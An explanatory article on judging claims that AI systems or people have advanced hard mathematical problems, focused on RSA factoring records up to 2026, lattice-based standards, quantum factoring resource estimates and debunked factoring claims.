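# How to verify claims that AI systems have advanced hard mathematical problems

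## What has to be checked when a hard problem is reported solved

Mathematicians and cryptographers both keep lists of unsolved problems. A solution is a gain for mathematicians, but cryptographers build systems that depend on the problems staying unsolved. The encryption that protects bank transfers and private messages rests on hardness assumptions, which are unproved beliefs that no efficient method solves a given problem. Finding such a method weakens the systems that rest on the assumption.

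AI systems now work on both lists. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and the company's Claude model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread, an event that Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) mentions among the reasons people took later rumours seriously. Reports like this tend to reach the public before outsiders have read the work. A security officer who has to decide whether to replace a system can't wait for a journal's verdict, and neither can a journalist. Five questions cover most of what such a person needs to know:

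1. Is the result correct?
2. Does it solve the stated problem at full strength?
3. Is it new?
4. Does it beat the baseline at sizes that matter?
5. How much of it did the AI do?

A result can be correct and still be of no interest. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out that software can certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

The second question matters because hard problems have easier versions. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a cipher that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2001. With a 128-bit key, it scrambles data in 10 rounds. Researchers regularly study weakened variants to learn how robust the full cipher is, as Anthropic's Frontier Red Team notes in its account of its AES work. An attack on a version with 7 of the 10 rounds, for example, is a real result, but it does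 not break the full cipher.

Novelty is hard to judge from outside because developers train AI models on much of the mathematical literature, and a model can reproduce an old proof without its user recognising the source. The baseline (the best method already known for the same task at the same size) is easier to look up, but people still forget to check it. A new program that factors 40-digit numbers may be correct without being an advance, because free software already does that on a laptop in about a second.

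The AI's contribution also has to be checked. In September 2026, an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number. According to Newsroom America, Claude coordinated computing capacity and did not find a new algorithm. The factors are correct and the number is large, but this is weak evidence that AI has advanced the mathematics of factoring. Outsiders usually have the least evidence about the AI's contribution, because the company holds the records of who did what.

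### Finding and checking

One way to find two smaller whole numbers whose product is 2773 is to divide it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The first fourteen primes fail, and the fifteenth, 47, divides 2773 exactly, giving 59. Someone checking this answer only has to multiply 47 by 59 and compare the product with 2773. They don't need to trust the finder or know the method used. The pair 47 and 59 is a certificate, a short object that lets anyone confirm an answer quickly.

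Finding the factors of a large number is vastly harder than checking them, and RSA, the best-known public-key encryption system, relies on this difference. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman described the system in 1978 in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*, with 2773 as their worked example. The owner of a key publishes 2773 and a second number, 17, and keeps a third number, 157, secret. To send the block 920, a correspondent raises it to the 17th power, divides by 2773 and transmits the remainder, 948. The ower raises 948 to the 157th power, divides by 2773 again, and gets 920 back as the remainder. Anyone who knows the factors of 2773, 47 and 59, can work out the secret 157 in a few steps, so the factors have to stay hidden. Because 2773 is easy to factor, Rivest and colleagues recommended numbers of about 200 digits. They estimated that factoring one by the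 fastest method they knew would need 1.2 × 10^23 operations, or 3.8 billion years at one operation per microsecond. A common size today is RSA-2048, whose public number has 2,048 binary digits, or 617 decimal digits.

That estimate described only the best method known in 1978. Rivest and colleagues could not prove that factoring is hard or that breaking RSA requires factoring, and they said so. They added that the only available test of an encryption scheme is whether anyone can think of a way to break it. Neither claim has been proved since. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) explains that the P versus NP question asks whether finding solutions to certain problems is significantly harder than checking them. That question remains open.

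The other important family of hardness assumptions is based on lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper, but cryptographers use grids in hundreds of dimensions. A typical problem is to find the grid point nearest to a given spot. This can be done by eye on graph paper, but nobody knows an efficient general method in hundreds of dimensions when the description of the grid is unhelpful.

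Many lattice-based systems use a variant called learning with errors (LWE). Regev (2010), in *The Learning With Errors Problem*, gives a small example. The secret is a list of four numbers, each between 0 and 16. The solver receives as many equations as they like about weighted sums of the four numbers, with all arithmetic done on a clock of 17 hours, but each equation is right only up to plus or minus 1. Without the errors, school algebra would recover the secret from four suitable equations. With them, each step of the algebra combines several errors into a bigger one, and the answer soon drowns. (In this toy a computer could simply try all 83,521 possible secrets. Real systems use hundreds of numbers and a much larger clock.)

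Regev attributes the appeal of LWE to a proof that it is as hard as the worst cases of certain lattice problems. The proof relates the difficulty of these problems but does not show that any of them is hard. A solution to LWE, however, is as easy to check as a factorisation. The checker substitutes the proposed secret into the equations and sees whether each comes out within 1. A wrong secret passes any single equation with probability 3/17, so its chance of passing twenty is below one in a trillion.

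Since nobody can prove these systems secure, NIST organises the attempts to break them. In December 2016 it called for public-key systems that would withstand quantum computers. The Quantum Insider's *NIST Releases Four PQC Algorithms For Standardization* (2023) reports that NIST had 82 submissions by the November 2017 deadline, that 69 met the entry requirements, and that 26 advanced to a second round after a year of public review. NIST analyses the candidates and publishes its findings, and its *Evaluation Criteria* (2017) encourages outsiders to do the same.

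Two of the standards that came out of this process, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, are based on lattice problems. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare. NIST called for further signature schemes in a separate competition in 2022, and its *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists those still in contention in May 2026. When a scheme survives such a competition, capable people have looked for a way to break it and published none. The strength of that evidence depends on how many people looked and for how long.

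Many results have no certificate that can be checked directly, the way a factorization can be checked by multiplying the factors. To be sure that a hundred-page proof is correct, a reader has to check every step, including the earlier theorems it relies on, because one false step can invalidate it. Nobody does this for every result they use. The Simons Foundation describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, in which researchers rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. An estimate of the resources an attack would need is even harder to verify, because every step can be valid while the assumptions about the machine are wrong.

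### Six forms of evidence

The forms of evidence, from the most checkable by a stranger to the least, are a certificate, an end-to-end demonstration, a formal proof, a written proof, a cost estimate and a bare announcement. This order has little to do with the importance of the result. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, cannot have a certificate like the factors 47 and 59, because it concerns infinitely many cases.

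A certificate confirms the answer to one instance but doesn't show how it was found. Someone could multiply two large primes and then announce the factors of the product, which would give a valid certificate without any factoring method. To prevent this, an end-to-end demonstration has another party choose a fresh instance, the claimant run the whole method on it, and others check the outcome, ideally by certificate. Anyone verifying the claim must then make sure that the instance was fresh and that no step received outside help, which is why this form of evidence ranks second even though it reveals more about the method. It also covers only the sizes tested. Success on 60-digit numbers is poor evidence about 600-digit ones if the computation required grows steeply between those sizes.

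Software called a proof assistant checks formal proofs. The most widely used is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. An author writes the theorem in Lean's language (the formal statement), then writes the proof in the same language, by hand or with an AI system. The definitions usually come from Mathlib, a shared library that people have reviewed. Lean turns the proof into elementary logical steps, and a small core program, the kernel, checks them and accepts or rejects the proof. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, and other people can repeat the check on their own computers.

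The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Suppose someone formalising "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" accidentally adds a condition that no number meets. The statement is then true only because it applies to nothing, and the kernel accepts a one-line proof of it. The Lean reference manual says that a successful check is meaningful only if the formal statement matches its intended informal meaning and nobody who wrote an imported library has tampered with how the statement is read.

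Tools can do part of this checking. One of them, Comparator, takes a challenge file containing the agreed theorem and a second file containing the claimed proof, then checks that the proof establishes the theorem using only permitted axioms (assumptions accepted without proof). In a discussion among Lean users about claimed proofs of open problems, Rute (2025) asked for challenge files that import nothing beyond Mathlib, so that everyone has a clear target. A person still has to read the agreed theorem, which may take minutes for a statement about whole numbers but far longer for one that depends on pages of new definitions.

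Readers have to do more work to check a written proof, because it skips the steps its author thought obvious. Someone without the relevant training can check almost nothing in it directly, but they can find out who has read it, whether those readers went through all of it or only the outline, and whether any of them had a reason to want it to fail.

Cost estimates rank below written proofs for the reason already given, and announcements with no paper, code or answer attached rank lowest. In the last two weeks of November 2026, people claimed on social media that RSA had been broken, but Martin reports that the claims were false. An announcement from a laboratory with a good record gives readers more reason to expect evidence than an anonymous post does, but they still need that evidence to check the result, such as two primes they can multiply together.

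### Asymptotic results and concrete costs

Headlines often conflate two kinds of claims about faster methods. An asymptotic result describes how the number of operations grows as the problem size n increases without limit. A concrete result gives the number of operations at one particular size, such as the key size in use. A method can be asymptotically faster than existing methods and still need far more operations at that size.

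In an invented example that describes no real attack, an old method takes 2^(0.3n) operations and a new one takes n^(5 log2 n), where log2 n is the power to which 2 must be raised to give n. The old method's growth is exponential, so doubling n squares the number of operations. The new method's growth is quasipolynomial, which Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes as n raised to a power that grows only like a power of log n. Once n is large enough, the new method takes fewer operations, and its advantage grows without limit. But n^(5 log2 n) equals 2^(5 (log2 n)^2), so at n = 256, where log2 n is 8, the new method takes 2^320 operations, while the old one takes about 2^77.

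| n | Old method, 2^(0.3n) | New method, n^(5 log2 n) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | about 2^77 | 2^320 |
| 1,024 | about 2^307 | 2^500 |
| 2,000 | 2^600 | about 2^601 |
| 4,096 | about 2^1229 | 2^720 |

At n = 256, the asymptotically faster method is about 2^243 times slower. It becomes faster only near n = 2,000, where both methods need around 2^600 operations, too many for anyone to run. If the systems in use have n = 256, the new method does not threaten them as it stands. It does show that increasing n adds less protection than people had thought, and it gives other researchers a method to improve. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, describes a real asymptotic gain of this kind, for a method that needs far more than 2^1000 quantum operations at the smallest sizes in use.

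Quantum factoring is the standard example of an improvement of that sort. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1, and for some problems it can use those combinations to reach an answer in far fewer steps. In *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, first presented in 1994, Shor proved that such a machine could factor a number in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits. No known method for ordinary computers comes close. The proof turns factoring into the problem of finding how soon a certain sequence repeats, which suits a quantum computer. The result was asymptotic and concerned a hypothetical machine, which Shor wrote that nobody knew how to build. It also led NIST to look for replacements for RSA.

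Estimates of the qubits a quantum computer would need to break RSA-2048 fell from about a billion in 2010 to about a million in 2025, according to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026). In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that it would take 20 million qubits running for eight hours. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, Gidney (2025) lowered the estimate to less than a million qubits running for less than a week. He kept the 2019 assumptions about the hardware, including an error in one of every thousand operations, so the saving in qubits came from better algorithms and better error correction.

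Other comparisons are less direct. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates about 23,000 qubits and 3.14 days. The apparent improvement is another fortyfold, but the calculation assumes a different type of qubit, in which one of the two basic kinds of error never occurs. It doesn't show whether engineers can build 23,000 such qubits.

Even theoretical estimates depend on how resources are counted. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, count Toffoli gates, an elementary operation that accounts for most of the resources these calculations need. For the same settings, Gidney's model gives 6.50 billion gates, while theirs gives 5.88 billion after some simplifications and with 36 more qubits counted. Their lowest figure, 0.828 billion, assumes that four runs of the machine are enough. A fifth run would raise it by a quarter, to 1.035 billion. Sharma and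 Lau disclose all this, and also that they extrapolate from samples, but a news story that carried only the lowest figure would leave these details out.

Formal proof can support part of such an estimate. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) contains a theorem that a quantum algorithm finds a factor of an RSA-2048 number with probability at least 2/3, using about 6,190 error-free qubits and 8.1 billion Toffoli gates. Anyone can rerun the proof check. But real qubits make errors, and the step from 6,190 perfect qubits to hundreds of thousands of imperfect ones depends on engineering assumptions that no proof assistant can verify.

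NIST met the same difficulty when it had to say how strong its new standards should be. In *Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, NIST expects "significant uncertainties" in any estimate, because someone may discover new quantum algorithms and nobody can predict the speed or price of future quantum computers. It therefore sets broad categories by comparison instead of giving exact figures. For a system to qualify for the lowest category, breaking it must take at least about as many computing resources as breaking AES with a 128-bit key, which NIST estimates at 2^143 elementary operations on an ordinary computer. The comparison must hold under every measure of those resources that NIST considers relevant to practice.

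The choice of measures for this comparison turned out to be contentious. In October 2023 the cryptographer D. J. Bernstein wrote to NIST's public mailing list about Kyber-512, a version of the lattice system that became ML-KEM. Bernstein (2023), in *NIST's criteria for attack-cost metrics*, argued that NIST had stopped requiring Kyber-512 to match AES in a plain count of operations and now relied on "realistic models of computation", and asked where it had defined them. NIST replied three days later that it did not believe the questions were in good faith and would not answer them. Bernstein's question was fair. Most of the work in some attacks is moving data in and out of a huge memory, and a plain count of operations leaves out much of that work. The same attack can therefore look easier than breaking AES by one measure and harder by another.

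## The RSA challenge numbers, from 1991 to 2026

Factoring records leave less room for disputes of that kind, because anyone can check an answer by multiplying the factors together. In March 1991, the company Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had founded to sell their encryption system published a list of numbers, each the product of two large primes, and offered cash prizes for factoring them. The company wanted to learn from the public's attempts how long a key had to be before nobody could break it.

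The inventors had done this once before, on a smaller scale. In August 1977, Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* printed a 129-digit number of theirs, a message encrypted with it, and an offer of $100 to the first person to read the message. Gardner reported Rivest's estimate that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years, but the number was factored 17 years later.

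### How the contest was built

The numbers on the 1991 list ranged from 100 to 500 digits in steps of ten. The mathematician Arjen Lenstra factored the smallest within weeks, and the largest have still not been factored. This range of sizes lets an observer see how large a number can be factored in a given year and how steeply the work grows from one step to the next, neither of which a single enormous number would have shown.

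In 2001 RSA Laboratories, the company's research arm, added eight numbers with fixed prizes, from $10,000 for RSA-576 to $200,000 for RSA-2048. It named these by their length in binary digits (bits), while the older numbers are named by their length in decimal digits. As *New RSA number factored* (2026) points out, RSA-768 is therefore smaller than RSA-260.

A fixed list also prevents people who claim a result from choosing their own number. Some very large numbers are easy to factor, such as those whose two prime factors are extremely close together. Someone who picks their own 2,048-bit number can pick an easy one, knowingly or not.

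The people who make the list could cheat too, and RSA Laboratories took some trouble to show that it hadn't. According to its own description, it generated the 2001 numbers on a laptop with no network connection. A hardware device supplied random bytes, and the company's ordinary key-generation software turned them into primes. The staff kept the products, discarded the primes and destroyed the laptop's hard drive. Each step answers a particular suspicion:

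- Random bytes from hardware make it hard to plant a weakness, since nobody chooses the primes.
- Ordinary key software makes the numbers representative of keys that customers use.
- Without a network connection or a surviving drive, no employee can leak the factors or sell them to someone who wants to announce a record.

Outsiders have to take the company's word about the hard drive. They can look for a planted weakness only after someone has found the factors.

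The prizes gave people a reason to publish, but they were small compared with what a working attack on 2,048-bit keys would be worth to a criminal or an intelligence agency. The unclaimed $200,000 prize is therefore decent evidence about what academics could do, but poor evidence about anyone who would keep an attack secret.

RSA Laboratories closed the contest in 2007, saying that the industry by then understood the strength of common encryption methods much better. Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* reports that the team that factored RSA-768 two years later was too late to collect the $50,000 prize once offered for it. People have continued to use the list since the contest closed.

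### The record up to 2020

| Number | Bits | Decimal digits | Factored | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | 426 | 129 | April 1994 | about 5,000 MIPS-years |
| RSA-155 | 512 | 155 | August 1999 | about 8,000 MIPS-years |
| RSA-768 | 768 | 232 | December 2009 | about 2,000 core-years |
| RSA-240 | 795 | 240 | December 2019 | about 900 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 829 | 250 | February 2020 | about 2,700 core-years |
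| RSA-260 | 862 | 260 | September 2026 | about 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 270 | September 2026 | about 30 GPU-years |

The units in the last column can't be compared directly. A MIPS-year is a year's work for a machine that performs a million instructions per second. A core-year is a year's work for one processor core, and cores improved a good deal between 2009 and 2019. A GPU-year is a year's work for one graphics processor, the kind of chip that also trains AI models.

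About 600 volunteers lent computer time for RSA-129 over eight months. The organisers then used the factors to decrypt Gardner's message, which read "The Magic Words are Squeamish Ossifrage". This confirmed the result a second time, since a wrong key would have produced gibberish. They concluded that any organisation prepared to spend a few million dollars could break the 512-bit keys then in common use. Five years later another team factored the 512-bit RSA-155 in seven months. *Factorization of a 512-Bit RSA Modulus* reports that the longest stage used about 300 computers at twelve sites in six countries.

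Every record since 1996 has used the same published method, the number field sieve. Most of the work is in a stage called sieving, which splits into small independent pieces that scattered machines can share. A formula for how the work grows with the size of the number gives each new record a baseline. By this formula, RSA-155 should have taken about seven times the work of the previous record. It took less, and the team credited better algorithms, mainly in the preparation before the sieving. The RSA-240 team likewise credited better algorithms with a threefold gain, according to a reader's comment under *RSA-240 Factored* (2019). A factoring record can therefore contain new mathematics, but finding it requires comparing the actual work with the predicted work, because the factors don't show how they were found.

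Together, these gains allowed a German team to factor RSA-200 in May 2005. Rivest and colleagues had recommended 200-digit numbers in 1978, estimating that factoring one would take 3.8 billion years.

The RSA-250 computation took a few months on tens of thousands of machines, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). The team used CADO-NFS, free software developed largely at the French research institute INRIA. Team member Nadia Heninger of the University of California San Diego argues in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) that regular records are needed to keep recommended key sizes up to date. Nobody announced a larger factorization for the next six years.

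### Two records in September 2026

On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". Readers could confirm that it does with one division. Lu gave no method beyond a remark about "good old paper and pencil". By the next day, Gudipati had entered the number in an online catalogue of primes as the larger factor of RSA-260 (*50286...78379 (130-digits)*, 2026).

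Outsiders did much worse at working out how Lu had done it. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that he had seemingly used no AI, and presumed that he had sampled primes at random until one divided the number evenly. That can't be right, because there are about 3 × 10^127 primes with 130 digits, and no collection of computers could try a noticeable fraction of them. The article was more reliable where it quoted Emmanuel Thomé, who had worked on RSA-250. He expected RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250 and called the feat "certainly feasible".

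Later accounts replaced both guesses. kjfriedo's Slovak-language report, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, says that GPUs and AI agents helped set the record. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks factoring records, says that AI helped adapt the existing method to GPUs. Lu estimated that the job would have cost about $400,000 at market prices, although it ran on spare capacity.

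The second record, the 270-digit factorisation mentioned earlier, came 16 days after the first. The engineer was Stephen Weis of Anthropic. His page, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), identifies the number, gives its two 135-digit factors and states that he factored it "with Claude" on 19 September. It does not include the method or computing time.

The name matters because the list contains two 270-digit numbers. Lu factored RSA-270, an 895-bit number from the 1991 series, in November 2026. Someone who read about "a 270-digit number", looked up RSA-270 and multiplied Weis's factors would get a different number and might reject a correct result.

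The figures for the effort come from other people's reports. *Is RSA broken?* gives about 30 GPU-years, on up to 2,048 GPUs over ten days. That works out to about 1,100 GPUs on average, a little over half the stated maximum. This is consistent with Ivezic's description of the GPUs as idle machines in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), since the number of idle machines varies over time.

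Newsroom America reports that Claude coordinated computing capacity, while Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, writes that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs. Both are probably true, since a run like this needs software that works on the chips and a way to distribute the pieces and collect the results. *Is RSA broken?* sums up the year's records as "faster engineering, not a math break". Weis does not divide the credit between himself and Claude on his page, so it is unclear how much he had to direct or correct it.

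### What the factors of RSA-896 prove

A headline about this result can claim that the factors are correct, that the computation was large, and that the method is new, but readers can verify only the first claim from the factors themselves.

Checking the multiplication takes moments. The factors end in 7919 and 3489, which multiply to 27,629,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 9391. Anyone can do this partial check on paper, and one line of code can check the full product. The one precaution is to take RSA-896 from an independent copy of the 2001 list, not from the page announcing the result, because a claimant could alter a few digits.

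The size of the computation is an inference, because someone who had obtained the primes from RSA Laboratories or knew a secret shortcut could have printed the same two numbers without a large computation. A leak is very unlikely if the company really destroyed the drive. A planted weakness is also unlikely. For example, the two primes differ by about 10^133, which is much too far apart for the shortcut that works on primes that are close together.

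Comparing the year's two records gives better evidence. The growth formula predicts that RSA-896 needs about 2.6 times the work of RSA-260, and the reported GPU-years differ by a factor of 2.2. The match is rough because the GPUs may have been different models, but it is what one would expect from two honest runs of the same method. Sieving also produces a huge number of small intermediate results that would be very hard to generate without doing the work. Outsiders could, in principle, get stronger proof by testing a random sample of them.

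As for a new method, nobody involved seems to have claimed one, and the numbers give no hint of one. From RSA-129 to RSA-250 the record grew by about 15 or 16 bits a year. Had it continued at that pace it would have stood near 930 bits in September 2026, so Weis's 896 is slightly behind the old trend. (How much people chose to spend affects this as well.)

The engineering gain looks real. By the growth formula, factoring RSA-896 takes nearly seven times as much work as factoring RSA-250, or roughly 18,000 core-years as the 2020 team measured them. It took 30 GPU-years, so each GPU did the work of about 600 of those cores. Some of this gain comes from newer hardware. The rest comes from adapting old software to chips it wasn't written for, and Claude may have made a substantial difference there. A fair description of the record would be that an AI system helped one engineer do in ten days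 what had previously taken a team of specialists, using a method those specialists had published.

### From 896 bits to 2,048

*Is RSA broken?* displays the record as 44% of the way to 2,048 bits. That is the correct ratio of lengths, but it is useless as a measure of progress because the work grows far faster than the length. By the site's estimate, factoring RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896, or a trillion GPU-years. The 2,048 GPUs used in the September run would need about 500 million years.

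This is an extrapolation from the growth formula, and the site lists what the formula omits, including the limits of computer memory. Comparing RSA keys with keys for ordinary ciphers gives a similar gap. *New RSA number factored* rates an 862-bit key as about as strong as a 74-bit key for an ordinary cipher, which an attacker could break by trying 2^74 possibilities. *Is RSA broken?* rates RSA-896 at about 76 bits and RSA-2048 at about 112, a difference of 36 bits, or a factor of about 70 billion. The two estimates of the gap agree to within a factor of two, but this is weak confirmation because such ratings rest largely on the same formula. All these figures assume that nobody finds a better method than the number field sieve.

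The site estimates that factoring RSA-1024 would take 30 times the work of RSA-896, or about 900 GPU-years. That is a little over five months on the same 2,048 GPUs, and large AI companies own many more GPUs than that. Anyone who still relies on a 1,024-bit key has good reason to replace it now, even if factoring methods don't improve.

NIST set the official deadline for 2,048-bit keys because of the threat from quantum computers. *Is RSA broken?* gives the timetable, which NIST made final in October 2026. Under this timetable, the agency discourages RSA at every key size after 2030 and forbids it after 2035 in the systems that its standards govern.

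## Factoring claims that failed on larger numbers

Anyone who found a much faster way to factor could prove it by publishing the factors of the next unfactored number on the RSA list. People who announce such a method usually publish weaker evidence, such as a few small examples and an estimate for large numbers. Outsiders then have to test whether the method works on numbers larger than its inventor tried.

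### Schnorr's claim to have destroyed RSA

In early March 2021, a paper by Claus Schnorr appeared in an online archive of cryptography research. Its abstract ended with "This destroyes the RSA cryptosystem." The claim drew attention because Schnorr, a German cryptographer, had invented a widely used signature scheme. Some suspected the paper was a fake, but several people in the industry confirmed that it was Schnorr's, according to the blog post *This destroyes the RSA cryptosystem*. Gutmann (2021), in *Another paper claiming to break RSA*, pointed out that the work dated from 2019 and that its text never mentioned RSA. The security writer Bruce Schneier replied "It does not" on 5 March, and added a week later that the sentence about RSA was no longer in the latest version (Schneier (2021), in *No, RSA Is Not Broken*).

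The July version of Schnorr (2021), *Fast Factoring Integers by SVP Algorithms, corrected*, restored the sentence and put the work of factoring a 400-bit number at 4.2 billion arithmetic operations, and an 800-bit number at 84 billion. By comparison, factoring the 795-bit RSA-240 had taken about 900 core-years. One core doing a billion operations a second would finish 84 billion in less than a minute and a half. Operations on long numbers are slower than that, but even if each took a thousand times as long, the job would take less than a day. People asked for a factored number and proposed RSA-260, but none came.

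The lack of factors was suspicious but didn't show where the method went wrong. Léo Ducas, a cryptographer at the Dutch research institute CWI, wrote and published *SchnorrGate*, a short program that followed the paper's 3 March version. The method has to collect several dozen intermediate results, called relations, before it can produce a factor, so Ducas counted how many relations it found in 1,000 trials with the settings Schnorr had proposed for 400-bit numbers.

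| Size of the number | Relations found in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|
| 10 bits | 353 |
| 20 bits | 65 |
| 40 bits | 0 |
| 400 bits | 0 |

The zero at 400 bits is weaker evidence than it looks. A method that succeeds in one trial out of 500 has about a 13% chance of finding nothing in 1,000 trials, and it would still collect enough relations if it ran for longer. The rows above it make the claim hard to believe. The success rate fell by four-fifths between 10 and 20 bits and had reached zero by 40, a size at which a laptop can try every possible prime factor. The method could work at 400 bits only if this trend reversed.

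Ducas acknowledged that the program might contain mistakes, and the code was public, so anyone could check it. He concluded only that the idea needed much larger lattices than Schnorr had claimed, which would make it far slower than existing methods. In a talk that May, *Schnorr's Approach to Factoring via Lattices*, Ducas (2021) called the general approach, which Schnorr had first proposed in 1991, "a deep and brilliant idea" that "doesn't seem to work". He compared it with the quadratic sieve, an older factoring method, and estimated that for a 100-bit number it would need a lattice of at least 50 dimensions to beat the sieve on just part of the work. Schnorr had claimed that 47 dimensions would be enough for a number four times as long.

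### Ten qubits and a 48-bit number

In December 2022, Yan, Tan and colleagues combined the method with a quantum computer. Their paper, *Factoring integers with sublinear resources on a superconducting quantum processor* (2022), used ten qubits to factor the 48-bit number 261,980,999,226,229, and estimated that 372 qubits would be enough to "challenge RSA-2048". The accepted estimate at the time was 20 million. The new figure was alarming because a processor with 433 qubits already existed, as Grebnev, Gavreev and colleagues (2023) noted in *Pitfalls of the sublinear QAOA-based factorization algorithm*. The magazine Discover wrote that the RSA numbers were "likely to fall like ten pins in the near future".

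The quantum processor did very little of the factoring. The experiment factored three numbers, of 11, 26 and 48 bits, and for each one Yan and colleagues obtained one relation from the processor and calculated the others numerically. The processor searched for the best of a set of candidates, and ten qubits can represent only 1,024 of them. It did better than chance, returning the best candidate in about 0.8% of runs, compared with 0.1% for random guessing and 2% in theory. But an ordinary computer can check all 1,024 candidates almost instantly.

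The theorist Scott Aaronson objected that nobody had given any reason to expect the quantum step to become an advantage on larger numbers. If it did, the problems above would not matter. The step uses QAOA, a general-purpose quantum method for finding good solutions by trial and adjustment, which is not guaranteed to be faster than an ordinary computer. Yan and colleagues estimated how many qubits a 2,048-bit number would need and how long a single run would take, but not how many runs would be needed. Near the end of the paper, they acknowledged that the speed-up was "unclear". In *Cargo Cult Quantum Factoring*, Aaronson wrote, "'Unclear' is an understatement here," and added that it would take a miracle for the approach to beat Schnorr's original method running on a laptop.

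Gui-Lu Long, one of the paper's authors, replied under the post that the team had described its work clearly and had said the running time was unknown. That is true, but the abstract, which is all most people read, mentions the 372 qubits without the caveat. Long also passed on a comment Peter Shor had given the *Financial Times*. Shor saw no error in the paper, but said the authors had "failed to address how fast the algorithm will run" and that it might still take millions of years.

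Aaronson's objection shows that the claim had no support, but not that the method fails. A defender could still answer that better quantum hardware might supply the missing speed. Tanuj Khattar and Noureldin Yosri of Google tested this without quantum hardware. They replaced the quantum step with an exhaustive search, which always finds the best candidate, so their program did at least as well as any quantum computer could have at that step. They ran it on larger numbers and released the code. The table gives the results for this exhaustive-search version from Khattar and Yosri (2023), *A comment on "Factoring integers with sublinear resources"*. The column of relations needed uses a rule of thumb from Yan and colleagues.

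| Size of the number | Relations found | Relations needed (approx.) | Factored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 291 | 288 | yes |
| 63 bits | 452 | 450 | yes |
| 70 bits | 1,064 | 1,058 | yes |
| 80 bits | 1,295 | 1,352 | no |
| 90 bits | 446 | 1,800 | no |
| 100 bits | 33 | 1,568 | no |

The largest success was therefore at 70 bits. Khattar and Yosri write in places that the method worked up to 80 bits, but their results list the 80-bit number as a failure. They tried only one number of each size, and the 80-bit run found about 96% of the relations it needed, so another 80-bit number might have succeeded. The exact limit matters little, because the share of needed relations found falls to 25% at 90 bits and 2% at 100. The program had already failed at 63 bits when it used QAOA instead of the perfect search.

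The exhaustive search also grows with the size of the number, from about 8 million candidates per attempt at 70 bits to 67 million at 80. At 120 and 128 bits, Khattar and Yosri had enough computing power only for a smaller lattice, which produced no relations. For RSA-2048 there would be 2^372 candidates, and even a machine that picked the best one instantly would be speeding up a method that had already stopped working on numbers nearly 2,000 bits shorter.

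Aaronson replied within days of the headlines, but this test didn't come until July 2023. In between, Grebnev and colleagues found the underlying gap by reading the papers. Neither Schnorr nor Yan and colleagues had worked out, in theory or by experiment, how large a lattice is needed to factor a number of a given size. Someone who has to respond in the first week can look for that kind of gap without running any code.

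### Small numbers and specially chosen ones

Some demonstrations work exactly as described but use numbers that were never hard to factor. In September 2019 the company Crown Sterling, which was promoting its own encryption products, showed an invited audience a laptop factoring two 256-bit RSA keys in about 50 seconds. A 256-bit number has 77 or 78 digits, while the smallest number on the RSA list has 100 and was factored in 1991. The demonstration needed no new method, and it gave no evidence about the security of the 2,048-bit keys that customers use.

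In 2024, researchers at Shanghai University factored a much smaller number still, only 22 bits long, on a quantum annealer made by the company D-Wave. Quantum annealers are specialised for optimisation problems. That October, news outlets announced in headlines that Chinese scientists had broken "military-grade encryption" with a quantum computer. Any 22-bit number that isn't prime has a prime factor below 2,048. Only 309 primes are that small, so dividing by each in turn, as with 2773, would take at most 309 steps.

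It wasn't a record either. *The State of Factoring on Quantum Computers* (Willsch, Hanussek and colleagues, 2024) gives the record for quantum hardware as 8,219,999, a 23-bit number that another team had factored on a D-Wave machine. Results of this size were still appearing in September 2026, when *Factoring six-digit integers with superconducting quantum circuits* (2026) described an experiment that can handle numbers up to 999,999. Any number in that range can be factored by trial division using only the 168 primes below 1,000.

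Larger numbers can be even easier to factor if someone picks them with care. In 2012 researchers factored 143 with four qubits by using the number's structure to shrink the quantum part of the problem in advance. Two years later others noticed that 56,153 shrinks to the same quantum part. As Gidney puts it, the 2012 factoring of 143 "was actually the 2012 factoring of 56153". Both numbers have two factors that differ in just two binary digits. The factors of 143 are 11 and 13, or 1011 and 1101 in binary, and those of 56,153 are 233 and 241, or 11101001 and 11110001.

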